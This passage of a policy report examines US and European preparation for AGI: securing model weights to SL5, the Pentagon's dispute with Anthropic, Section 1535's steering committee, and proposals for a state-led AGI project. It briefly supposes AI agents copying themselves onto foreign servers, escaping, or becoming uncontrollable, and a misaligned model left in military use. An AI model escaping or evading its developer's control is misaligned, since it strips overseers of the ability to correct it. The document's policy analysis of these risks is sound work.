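Copying a two-terabyte model would take 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but about 231 days if the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second. That rate would still let a few hundred AI agents send out text at once, but it would be far too slow for a service with millions of customers. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work.

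### What the highest level would demand

At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when serving customers. It would supervise everyone who entered the room where the weights are stored, build its own software or buy it from extremely reliable suppliers, and provide personal protection for executives. It would have to put security ahead of keeping the system running, so engineers facing a serious fault couldn't just plug in a laptop to diagnose it.

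RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. In the draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial chip makers generally don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip, so companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

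Isolation may also make it harder to train across several sites. The draft would require large transfers between secure sites to travel on encrypted disks, because Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even multiple layers of encryption could protect a long-distance link from a leading state. A company might therefore have to choose between spreading out its training, which would make it harder to bomb, and concentrating it, which would make it easier to guard against theft.

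### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would stop criminals but not a determined state. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them between SL2 and SL3, and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. These estimates fit what is known, though companies don't publish enough to check them. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company launched it to selected partners. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but a leading state could probably have gained at least the same access.

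The task force wants companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the draft's main use case, a company close to automating its AI research. OpenAI has said that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that, on the default path, automation seems likely to come before SL5.

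Companies also have too little reason to pay for this much security. Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the programme saves it an expected $0.5 billion, which is less than the programme costs. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to everyone else, the programme's expected benefit to the country is $2.5 billion. That gap is a good argument for public money or regulation. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute, since companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and sometimes lack measurable thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

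### A partnership to guard frontier models

In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the intelligence agencies to track foreign AI and offered AI companies help with security. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help protect data centres, and pay for or carry out security research that companies couldn't do alone.

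Governments could also help vet employees, which may be the most valuable help they can offer. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a leading state, because a company can't look up whether an applicant has met a known foreign intelligence officer. But government vetting could be biased against foreign-born researchers, as some counterintelligence work has been, so rejected applicants should be able to appeal.

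The case for protecting data centres has become more concrete. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, Iranian drone strikes earlier in 2026 cut power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

The memorandum also covers distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House accused China in April of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation doesn't require the model's weights, so even perfect protection of them wouldn't prevent it. Companies can look for suspicious accounts, but an attacker banned by one can move to another, so it would help if companies shared warnings.

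### Can a supplier switch off the military's AI?

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year.

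This came out of a dispute with Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, and that in February Anthropic questioned its reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The company's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on the court's opinion:

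1. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. It refused on 26 February.
3. On 3 March he formally found that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk".
4. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

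Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

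When the government disliked Anthropic's terms, it called the company a security risk, which is a good example of securitization. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon would answer that armed forces can't treat a model they are using in the middle of an operation like an office software subscription.

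In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former NSA official Vinh Nguyen separates two issues that the dispute mixed together: who controls a system once the military has it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. The ban on disabling systems gives control to the government, which seems reasonable because no general would want a missile that its manufacturer could switch off. But the ban doesn't settle who decides which uses are acceptable, and Nguyen thinks Congress should set those limits.

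The ban could also make it harder to deal with a dangerous model. If a developer discovered that a model in military use was misaligned, the developer would need the government's approval to withdraw or repair it. The memorandum requires agencies to be able to monitor and correct their AI systems, but the developer might understand the problem long before they did. Contracts should therefore name an official who can approve an urgent repair at any hour.

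The government can also interrupt service, as the June export controls on two Anthropic models showed. The memorandum's instruction to buy from several companies would help with interruptions whether a supplier or the government caused them. The Pentagon had already made agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

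Agencies still have to write the memorandum's demands into individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see the wording of the clauses. Although the government calls Anthropic a risk, the NSA has reportedly kept using the company's Mythos model, which suggests that the government finds some models too useful to give up.

### Security guidance from the NSA

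In December 2025, Congress told the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the agency to identify:

- weaknesses peculiar to advanced AI
- the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a rival most if it got into them
- ways to detect an attack, respond to it and recover.

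The NSA probably knows more than any company about how states break into networks, partly because it does so itself. But section 6601 gives the agency no deadline, and companies don't have to follow its guidance. The NSA can also classify the guidance, which would hide it from attackers and from any developer without cleared staff. A public version with a classified supplement would probably be best.

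Section 1513 of the same act may do more. Kraus explains that it requires the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts and put them into the relevant contracts. This gives the government leverage only over companies that sell to it, and the standards might not protect a model that a company keeps for its own research.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI?

Some people want the government to lead the development of AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI systems doing AI research could produce superintelligence soon after. He thought AI companies' security was so poor that they were in effect giving their secrets to China. He expected the government to start a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought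 it should. Companies might still take part, as Boeing and Lockheed do in building weapons, but the government would be in charge and the main researchers would work in secure facilities.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme to develop AGI, under which the government could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would put those orders ahead of other customers'. It didn't say who would run the programme or control the finished AGI.

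Trump signed an order starting the Genesis Mission a year later, and the order itself compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The three are quite different:

| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An atomic bomb | AGI before China | Faster scientific research using AI |
| Leadership | The US Army | Unspecified | The Energy Department |
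| Companies' part | Building and running plants for the government | Long government contracts to develop AGI | Supplying AI and computing while keeping their own projects |
| Secrecy | Almost total | Unspecified | Mostly open, with protection for sensitive data and research |

*Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, signed memorandums of understanding on the Genesis Mission in December 2025. Such memorandums usually commit companies to cooperate but give the government no control over them.

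The Genesis Mission shares some institutions with the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which began as parts of the Manhattan Project and have secure buildings, supercomputers and many scientists with security clearances. The June memorandum also requires the department to apply AI to national security through the mission. A president who wanted a state-led AGI project could start there, but would still need a great deal of money from Congress and either the companies' cooperation or the power to compel it.

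### Would one project be easier to protect?

Supporters of centralisation say a government can guard one project better than several companies. Suppose five companies are close to the frontier and a rival has an independent 20 percent chance of stealing from each. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If one project replaced all five and was no easier to steal from, the chance would fall to 20 percent.

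Rivals would probably try much harder to steal from that one project, and a thief might find everyone's best ideas in one place. The government could also protect the companies without merging them. If this cut the chance of theft at each of the five to 4 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent, slightly lower than with the single project. The quality of protection at each site therefore matters as much as the number of sites.

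The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for securing AI through a single project. The US Army controlled where people lived and what they could say in their letters, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb. AI companies are probably far easier to infiltrate than wartime Los Alamos was, but that is at least as good a reason to improve their security as to create a single project.

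### Would it leave more time for safety?

A developer can slow down to make its AI safer only until its nearest competitor catches up. If the leading American company is one month ahead of the next American company and seven months ahead of China, it can slow down for one month. Merging the American companies would give the combined project seven months. Aschenbrenner emphasized this point, arguing that a comfortable lead over China would let the United States use some of that time for safety at the most dangerous stage.

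The project would have to choose to use the time that way. The commission described its programme as "racing" to AGI, and the project's leaders would be under pressure to show results. Companies could gain some of the same time without a merger by agreeing to pace their development, though they might cheat. The seven months would also be lost if China stole the weights.

A government project might make China speed up, too. Chinese leaders would find it harder to dismiss the project as ordinary business, and might merge their own companies or prepare to sabotage it. The best counterargument is that a single project could also make diplomacy easier, because Beijing would have one organisation to deal with and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. That would help a lot if Washington wanted an agreement, but not much if the purpose of the project was to win.

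Secrecy could also slow safety research. Outside researchers find problems that a developer misses, and companies learn from one another's mistakes. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI's incident had been classified, Anthropic might not have known to look. Governments do sometimes share safety methods with rivals. In the 1960s American officials publicised the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviets would adopt something similar. Cleared reviewers could also replace some of the outside scrutiny, but there would be far fewer of them than there are researchers who can now examine public models.

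Strong security brings some of this burden no matter who is in charge. Under the draft SL5 standard, work that needs direct access to a model's weights must be done in an isolated area where only approved code can run. That includes interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Much of its value comes from trying new ideas quickly. Locking up a model so tightly that safety researchers couldn't study it would be a mistake.

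### Who would control it?

Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to leave a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons to the heads of start-ups. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company's board answers mainly to its investors. A government project would answer to an elected president and to Congress.

Secrecy greatly weakens that accountability. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project until he became president, though he had been vice president for nearly three months. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the project didn't know what the money was for.

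In a 2024 paper for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several developers, none can easily use AI to dominate the others, and each has some ability to expose abuses. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company, and the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. In a single state project, a director who objected to a use of AI could resign, but the government would keep the AI.

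People who side with the Pentagon in that dispute will see this as an advantage of centralisation, but future presidents would inherit the power, including ones they distrust. Supporters can fairly reply that private development could also concentrate power, if one company pulled far ahead and nobody could restrain it. Licensing, audits and antitrust law could reduce that danger, and would be easier to reverse than a merger.

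If Congress ever created a state-led AGI project, it could require that several branches of government share control and that inspectors have full access. It would need to set these requirements at the start. Congress put nuclear research under a civilian commission in 1946, a year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs. If Congress waited that long with AGI, the people running the project might be able to stop such a law from passing.

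## How far the US government has acted on the plans

Congress has not created a state-led AGI project, but it has ordered the Pentagon to study AGI, and the White House has given agencies a good deal of work on AI security. Governments announce many things they never do, so it helps to ask how far each measure has climbed a ladder with five rungs:

1. Mentioned: an official document, speech or bill refers to it.
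2. Assigned: a named official or office has the job, ideally with a deadline.
3. Funded and staffed: that office has money and people for it.
4. Exercised: those people have practised it.
5. Ready to use: an official could start it tonight, knowing whom to call and which law applies.

The ladder tracks effort rather than quality. The US health department had reached the fourth rung on pandemic flu when it ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019, but the country still lacked supplies when Covid arrived. The ladder also leaves out classified plans, so a measure may be further along than the public record shows.

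The first rung became almost meaningless on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. Searches for government work on superintelligence will therefore now return a lot of ordinary software. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new name suggests the office is preparing for superintelligence, but the Pentagon said its existing programmes would carry on as before.

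### Section 1535

Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is the clearest case for tracing how far the government has acted, because it mentions AGI and specifies who must do what by when.

Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an AGI steering committee. In December, House and Senate negotiators put a rewritten version into their compromise defence bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, and the defence bill became law on 18 December. Congress renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and widened its subject to advanced AI. It also dropped Rounds's suggestions for funding AGI, such as loans and purchase commitments, and added a requirement that the committee meet at least once every three months.

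The negotiators also removed the Senate bill's definition of AGI, which was AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The law still uses the term but leaves the committee to define it, so members who think AGI is decades away could choose a strict definition and do very little. The committee's first duty limits this risk because it covers any system "more advanced than any existing" one, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

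Two people chair the committee: the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the military's second-highest officer, who is vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The law names 11 other members, including the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The text on AGORA gives them six jobs:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than today's, and for reducing its risks
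- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, and over what periods
- assess how adversaries might use AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- work out how advanced AI in Pentagon networks would affect future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting it, with guardrails, measurable goals and ways for people to override it
- develop options for defending against an adversary's advanced AI.

The committee's members include the under secretaries for research, intelligence, budgets and weapons purchases, but not the under secretary for policy, whose office helps oversee the military's contingency plans. The secretary of defense can add other people, and should probably add this one. The law also doesn't require the committee to write a contingency plan or run an exercise.

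### Has the committee met?

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reports that as of 30 June no public material showed whether it had done so or whether the committee had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that it failed to act. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

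The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, eight weeks from now, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If the committee started on time and met only as often as the law requires, it would have met three or four times by then. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models would grow about sevenfold in the ten months between that start and the due date, so a paper the members' staff drafted in the spring would need a lot of rewriting by the winter.

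Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people who can write a satisfactory report but can't settle disagreements between the services. This seems likely unless one of the chairs takes a personal interest. The Pentagon's January AI strategy may not encourage that, since it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

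On the public evidence, section 1535 is on the second rung. It may have little time to move higher, because the committee expires on 31 December 2027. If METR's trend continued, the best models would reach a time horizon of one working month only about three months before then. Congress would have to renew the committee for it to be of any use in the last two years of the decade.

Section 1533 of the same act has a similar timing problem. It requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing the department's major systems by January 2028. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems used solely for research or testing. An early AGI might well go first to a few dozen military hackers or researchers, so the Pentagon's most capable system could be left out of the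 assessment.

### The AGI Preparedness amendment

Representative Pat Harrigan's amendment of June 2026 would go much further. Besides the exercises and response plans, the House Rules Committee text would have the Pentagon's AI office define several tiers of AGI by capability, look for gaps in the department's legal powers, and assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secure AGI project. Within a year, the office would also need a plan for adding its findings to the military's contingency plans.

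Under the amendment, a new cell would continuously monitor Chinese progress towards AGI. It would keep a classified database of China's military AI programmes, the people who run them and their suppliers, and write an assessment at least once a year. An annual assessment alone would be too infrequent, because model capabilities change in months.

The staffing requirements may be the best part of Harrigan's amendment. Every year the Pentagon would have to tell Congress how many AGI preparedness posts it had authorised, how many it had filled and how quickly people were leaving. At least half the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they would spend at least 90 days at an AI company or laboratory to keep their knowledge current. The amendment doesn't provide any money for this, so even if it became law, it would reach the third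 rung only once it was funded.

Representative John Moolenaar had proposed a Pentagon initiative on very advanced AI a year earlier, in August 2025. The text of his proposal, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), contains much the same instruction to study AI companies' own safety frameworks. Section 1535 doesn't include that instruction.

The House Rules Committee listed Harrigan's amendment for ten minutes of floor debate on the 2027 defence act. The amendment is about AGI, but the summary on the list doesn't mention AGI and describes an effort to track China's AI and prepare to counter hostile AI. The same list includes proposals to renew the Defense Production Act, to check whether security tools for AI data centres can cope with foreign spies, and to give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats.

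The list doesn't show whether the House adopted the amendment. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported on 23 July that the House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two versions of the 2027 act, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Even if the House adopted Harrigan's amendment, it would remain a proposal until it survived negotiations between the two chambers and became law.

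### Who is responsible, and how many people they have

Responsibility for AI security has spread across so many agencies that Horizon published a guide to them in June 2026, after Trump's executive order and national security memorandum. The table combines information from the guide with later changes.

| Office | Main jobs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Deciding which models count as covered; helping companies guard their models | It has deep technical expertise, but mainly in hacking and security. |
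| Treasury | Running the clearinghouse for software flaws; helping to lead work on the hacking benchmark | It had little to do with AI policy before April 2026. |
| CISA | Securing civilian agencies; helping infrastructure operators | By June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advising on nearly every part of the executive order | It has a few dozen staff, and some AI specialists left in the spring. |
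| CAISSI | Testing models with their developers | It is very small and has no permanent leader. |
| Director of national intelligence | Tracking foreign AI; chairing the Super Intelligence Force | The task force can't give companies legally binding orders. |
| Energy Department | Providing secure computing and scientific expertise | The executive order gives it no job. |

None of these jobs is specifically about AGI. Several offices would be working within days on a model that was excellent at hacking, but no office would clearly be responsible for one that could replace most of a company's researchers or that its developer could no longer control. The task force might claim that responsibility.

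In RAND's games, the national security adviser leads the cabinet members through the crisis. The executive order, however, gives the National Security Council no role. When Horizon wrote its guide, Marco Rubio was both national security adviser and secretary of state, so in a crisis involving China he would have had to chair the discussion, argue the State Department's case and probably call Chinese officials.

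Horizon was recruiting for a fellowship that places AI experts in government, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage. But government auditors found a similar shortage inside the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that an office given the job in 2022 of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The office was therefore still understaffed about four years after it was given the job, which is much more conventional than preparing for AGI.

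The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for defence and intelligence. A House discussion draft from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about 0.01 percent of the defence bill, though more than either CNAS or the Institute for Progress asked for. But a discussion draft is not yet a bill, and even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

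Hiring is harder to fix, since the best candidates can earn far more at AI companies. Trump's memorandum told the government's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom agencies could call on. A reserve suits emergencies, when the government would need many experts for a few weeks but could not keep them all on its payroll. But their employers might need them at the same time, so the reserve should include people from universities and from companies that don't build frontier models.

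### What the president said

On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the safety accord with six AI companies, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

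Trump's tone softened more than his policy changed. He had postponed the executive order in May because of worries about the US lead over China, and in November he made keeping that lead a condition for guardrails. Someone can also think the risk of human extinction is a hoax and still want to stop hackers from stealing from banks. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards. That would fit everything Trump said in those three months.

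The president's statements still affect how far measures advance. A deputy secretary choosing between an AGI committee and a delayed submarine programme will notice which one the president takes seriously. If Trump thinks AI needs guardrails against criminals and spies, officials can expect credit for work on cyberattacks and perhaps ridicule for work on loss of control. The accord and the task force show that he will act on AI risks when they look concrete, so an official who wants his attention would do better describing a specific incident than talking about AGI.

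### The recommendations on the ladder

The table below places the main recommendations on the ladder. Where the government has done more about AI in general than about AGI, the table shows both positions.

| Recommendation | What the government has done | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models before release (CNAS) | CAISSI and other agencies test models that companies volunteer. | Ready to use, if the company is willing |
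| Run crisis exercises (RAND) | CISA and the Army have practised for AI-related cyber incidents. Harrigan's amendment would add AGI. | Exercised for cyber incidents; mentioned for AGI |
| Track foreign progress towards AGI (CNAS, Institute for Progress) | Trump told the director of national intelligence to give priority to threatening foreign AI. | Assigned for AI; mentioned for AGI |
| Set up a senior committee on AGI (SCSP) | Congress ordered one in section 1535. | Assigned |
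| Protect model weights from foreign states (RAND) | The NSA has orders to write guidance and work with willing companies. | Assigned |
| Write emergency playbooks (CNAS, RAND) | The task force is working on a system for reporting incidents and has until February to settle its wider approach. | Assigned in part |
| Open a channel to Beijing on AI (CNAS, players in RAND's games) | The two countries' leaders told their representatives in May to set one up. | Assigned |
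| Give CAISSI a much larger budget (CNAS, Institute for Progress) | A House discussion draft would authorise it. | Mentioned |
| Protect AI whistleblowers (CNAS) | Members of Congress introduced a bill in May 2025. | Mentioned |
| Start a government programme to build AGI (US-China commission) | Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess the idea. | Mentioned |

Half of the ten recommendations are on the second rung, as one would expect of a government acting quickly, because it can assign a job with a signature but needs money and people to reach the next rung. The two recommendations that got further both built on existing work. CAISSI signed its first testing agreements in 2024, and CISA and the armed forces were running cyber exercises long before AI agents became a concern.

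Some of these measures should stay at their current stage. The argument for planning under uncertainty supports preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, and a government AGI programme is neither. The lack of emergency playbooks and exercises is more worrying, because these meet both conditions. The steering committee responsible for preparing the Pentagon for AGI could hold its first exercise at its next quarterly meeting for very little money. The law names 13 members, which is enough for one of RAND's two-hour games.

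### Is this preparation for AGI?

One reading is that hacking drove nearly everything the government did in 2026, and that AGI planning had little to do with it. The timing supports this. Think tanks had been calling for stronger testing and emergency plans for months or years before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Within two months of the announcement, Trump had signed an executive order and a memorandum, and the Treasury, which was new to the subject, had a leading role. The government chooses which models to examine using a benchmark that measures only their hacking ability. The accord and the task force followed a summer in which AI models broke into real companies.

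The other interpretation is that the government is making general preparations for AGI under the name of cybersecurity. Most of these arrangements would work for other dangers. A company with a number to call when its agent files false visa applications can call the same number when an agent copies itself onto foreign servers. Testers given access to a model to check its hacking ability could also check whether it can design a biological virus or do AI research. The Super Intelligence Force has already asked the president's science advisers to look at biological risks and the control of models.

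AGI proposals may also do better in Washington under another name. The title of Rounds's proposed committee included the word "general", but the version that became law did not, and the official summary of Harrigan's amendment left AGI out. Neither is strong evidence of a strategy, since the negotiators may simply have wanted a broader committee, and summaries have to be short.

The first reading seems mostly right about causes, but it doesn't account for section 1535, which Congress passed four months before Mythos, or the testing agreements of 2024. Those agreements also support the case for planning, because when Mythos arrived, the government already had an office that knew how to test models and a working relationship with the company. Joel Predd's claim that AGI policy will emerge through crises fits this well, provided that someone has done the groundwork.

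Work on cybersecurity partly prepares the government for AGI. It provides access to models, contacts at the AI companies and some practice in using both. The president would still have to decide whether to believe a company that claims to have reached AGI, what to offer China if an AI system escapes, and when a lead in AI is worth risking war. The work also does little about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

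A serious scare in another field would help show which reading is better. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many people doubt this. The cyber measures would prove to be general preparation if the government could respond with its existing offices and agreements, but not if the health agencies had to start from scratch, as the Treasury did in April. The steering committee's report should provide some evidence sooner, because the law requires it to cover AGI and not only hacking.

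## Planning for AGI in Europe, Canada, the United Kingdom and China

American officials can usually ask a company in their own country about a new frontier model, an option most other governments lack. AGI would expose those governments to many of the same cyberattacks, job losses and shifts in military power, but they might hear about it late, get access even later, and have no say in what the developer does with it.

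The export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to turn off two models for everyone, showed how exposed countries are when they rely on American AI. A European bank using one of those models to look for weaknesses in its systems would have had to stop because of a foreign government's orders.

Access can also come late. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months. In the earlier example, the developer used its model Heron internally for six months before giving it to partners. If European agencies got Heron three months after the partners, the developer's newest model by then could handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as Heron could, compared with 2.6 times when American officials first got access.

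### Europe's timetable and its position

The fullest study of this problem is *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in December 2025. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

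Forecasts are part of the evidence. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave human-level machine intelligence a 25 percent chance by the early 2030s and 50 percent by the 2040s. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024, the median had moved to 2031. A 2023 review by Epoch AI found that formal models put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 8 percent, while forecasts based on judgement put it at about 25 percent.

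Negele and colleagues then looked for barriers that would stop progress before AGI and found no clear one. The computing power used to train frontier models was growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these increased effective computing power roughly 15-fold a year. Shortages of electricity, money or good data might slow this growth.

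Some of this is already out of date. Negele and colleagues used METR's old doubling time and expected AI to manage month-long software tasks by 2031. The current pace implies a date more than three years earlier. This doesn't bring AGI forward by the same amount, because most cognitive work isn't programming, but European officials should probably take the "or earlier" more seriously than they did a year ago.

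On Europe's position, the study is gloomy:

- European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones.
- The EU had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75 percent in the United States and 14 percent in China. The data cover only a fifth of AI supercomputers at most, so the exact shares are doubtful.
- Mistral, the leading European developer, had revenue of $30 million in 2024. OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025.
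- The EU's AI Office, which enforces its rules on general-purpose models, started with €46 million, less than half of what its British counterpart got. It has no mandate for defence or national security, which belong to the member states.

Europe's best-known source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In principle, the EU could threaten to withhold machines or maintenance if Washington cut off its access to AI. But ASML depends on American technology, including a laser division in the United States, and Europe depends on the United States for its defence. Withholding new machines would also take effect slowly, because chip factories would still have their old ones, whereas a company can withdraw an AI model within hours. Refusing maintenance would do damage sooner but would be much more hostile.

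### The proposal for an AGI preparedness report

Negele and colleagues recommended a further report rather than a list of policies. They wanted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to ask someone with high political standing and technical credibility to write an "AGI Preparedness Report". The writer would have a small expert team, freedom from political pressure, and ideally six months to finish. The report would go to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could contribute to international stability.

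Negele and colleagues took Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as their model. A year after its publication, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues argue that a report is still worthwhile because a wrong decision could waste hundreds of billions of euros, and no single department or country can plan for something that affects defence, jobs and foreign policy at once. A report might also make it easier for leaders to defend unpopular measures.

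That is a reasonable case for studying large investments, but a weaker one for delaying emergency arrangements. The Commission could agree on whom to call in each capital before deciding how many data centres Europe needs.

One especially useful question proposed for the report is what should trigger faster decisions. Negele and colleagues suggest signs such as AI that works independently on month-long tasks, or widespread job disruption. Officials in RAND's European exercises lost time because they had no such thresholds. The problem is worse for the EU as a whole, since decisions on foreign policy and taxation generally require unanimity. Hungary once used its veto to hold up €18 billion in aid to Ukraine.

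### Did the EU take it up?

No EU body appears to have commissioned the report. If von der Leyen had done so when the proposal came out, it would have been due in June 2026.

The nearest official equivalent was an expert forum that the AI Office convened in April. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, who thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They put computing infrastructure and energy first, and wanted Europe to secure access to foreign models as well as build its own. But the findings are not the Commission's official position, and the AI Office had yet to prioritise the recommendations. The AI Office is also a much more junior sponsor than Negele and colleagues had in mind.

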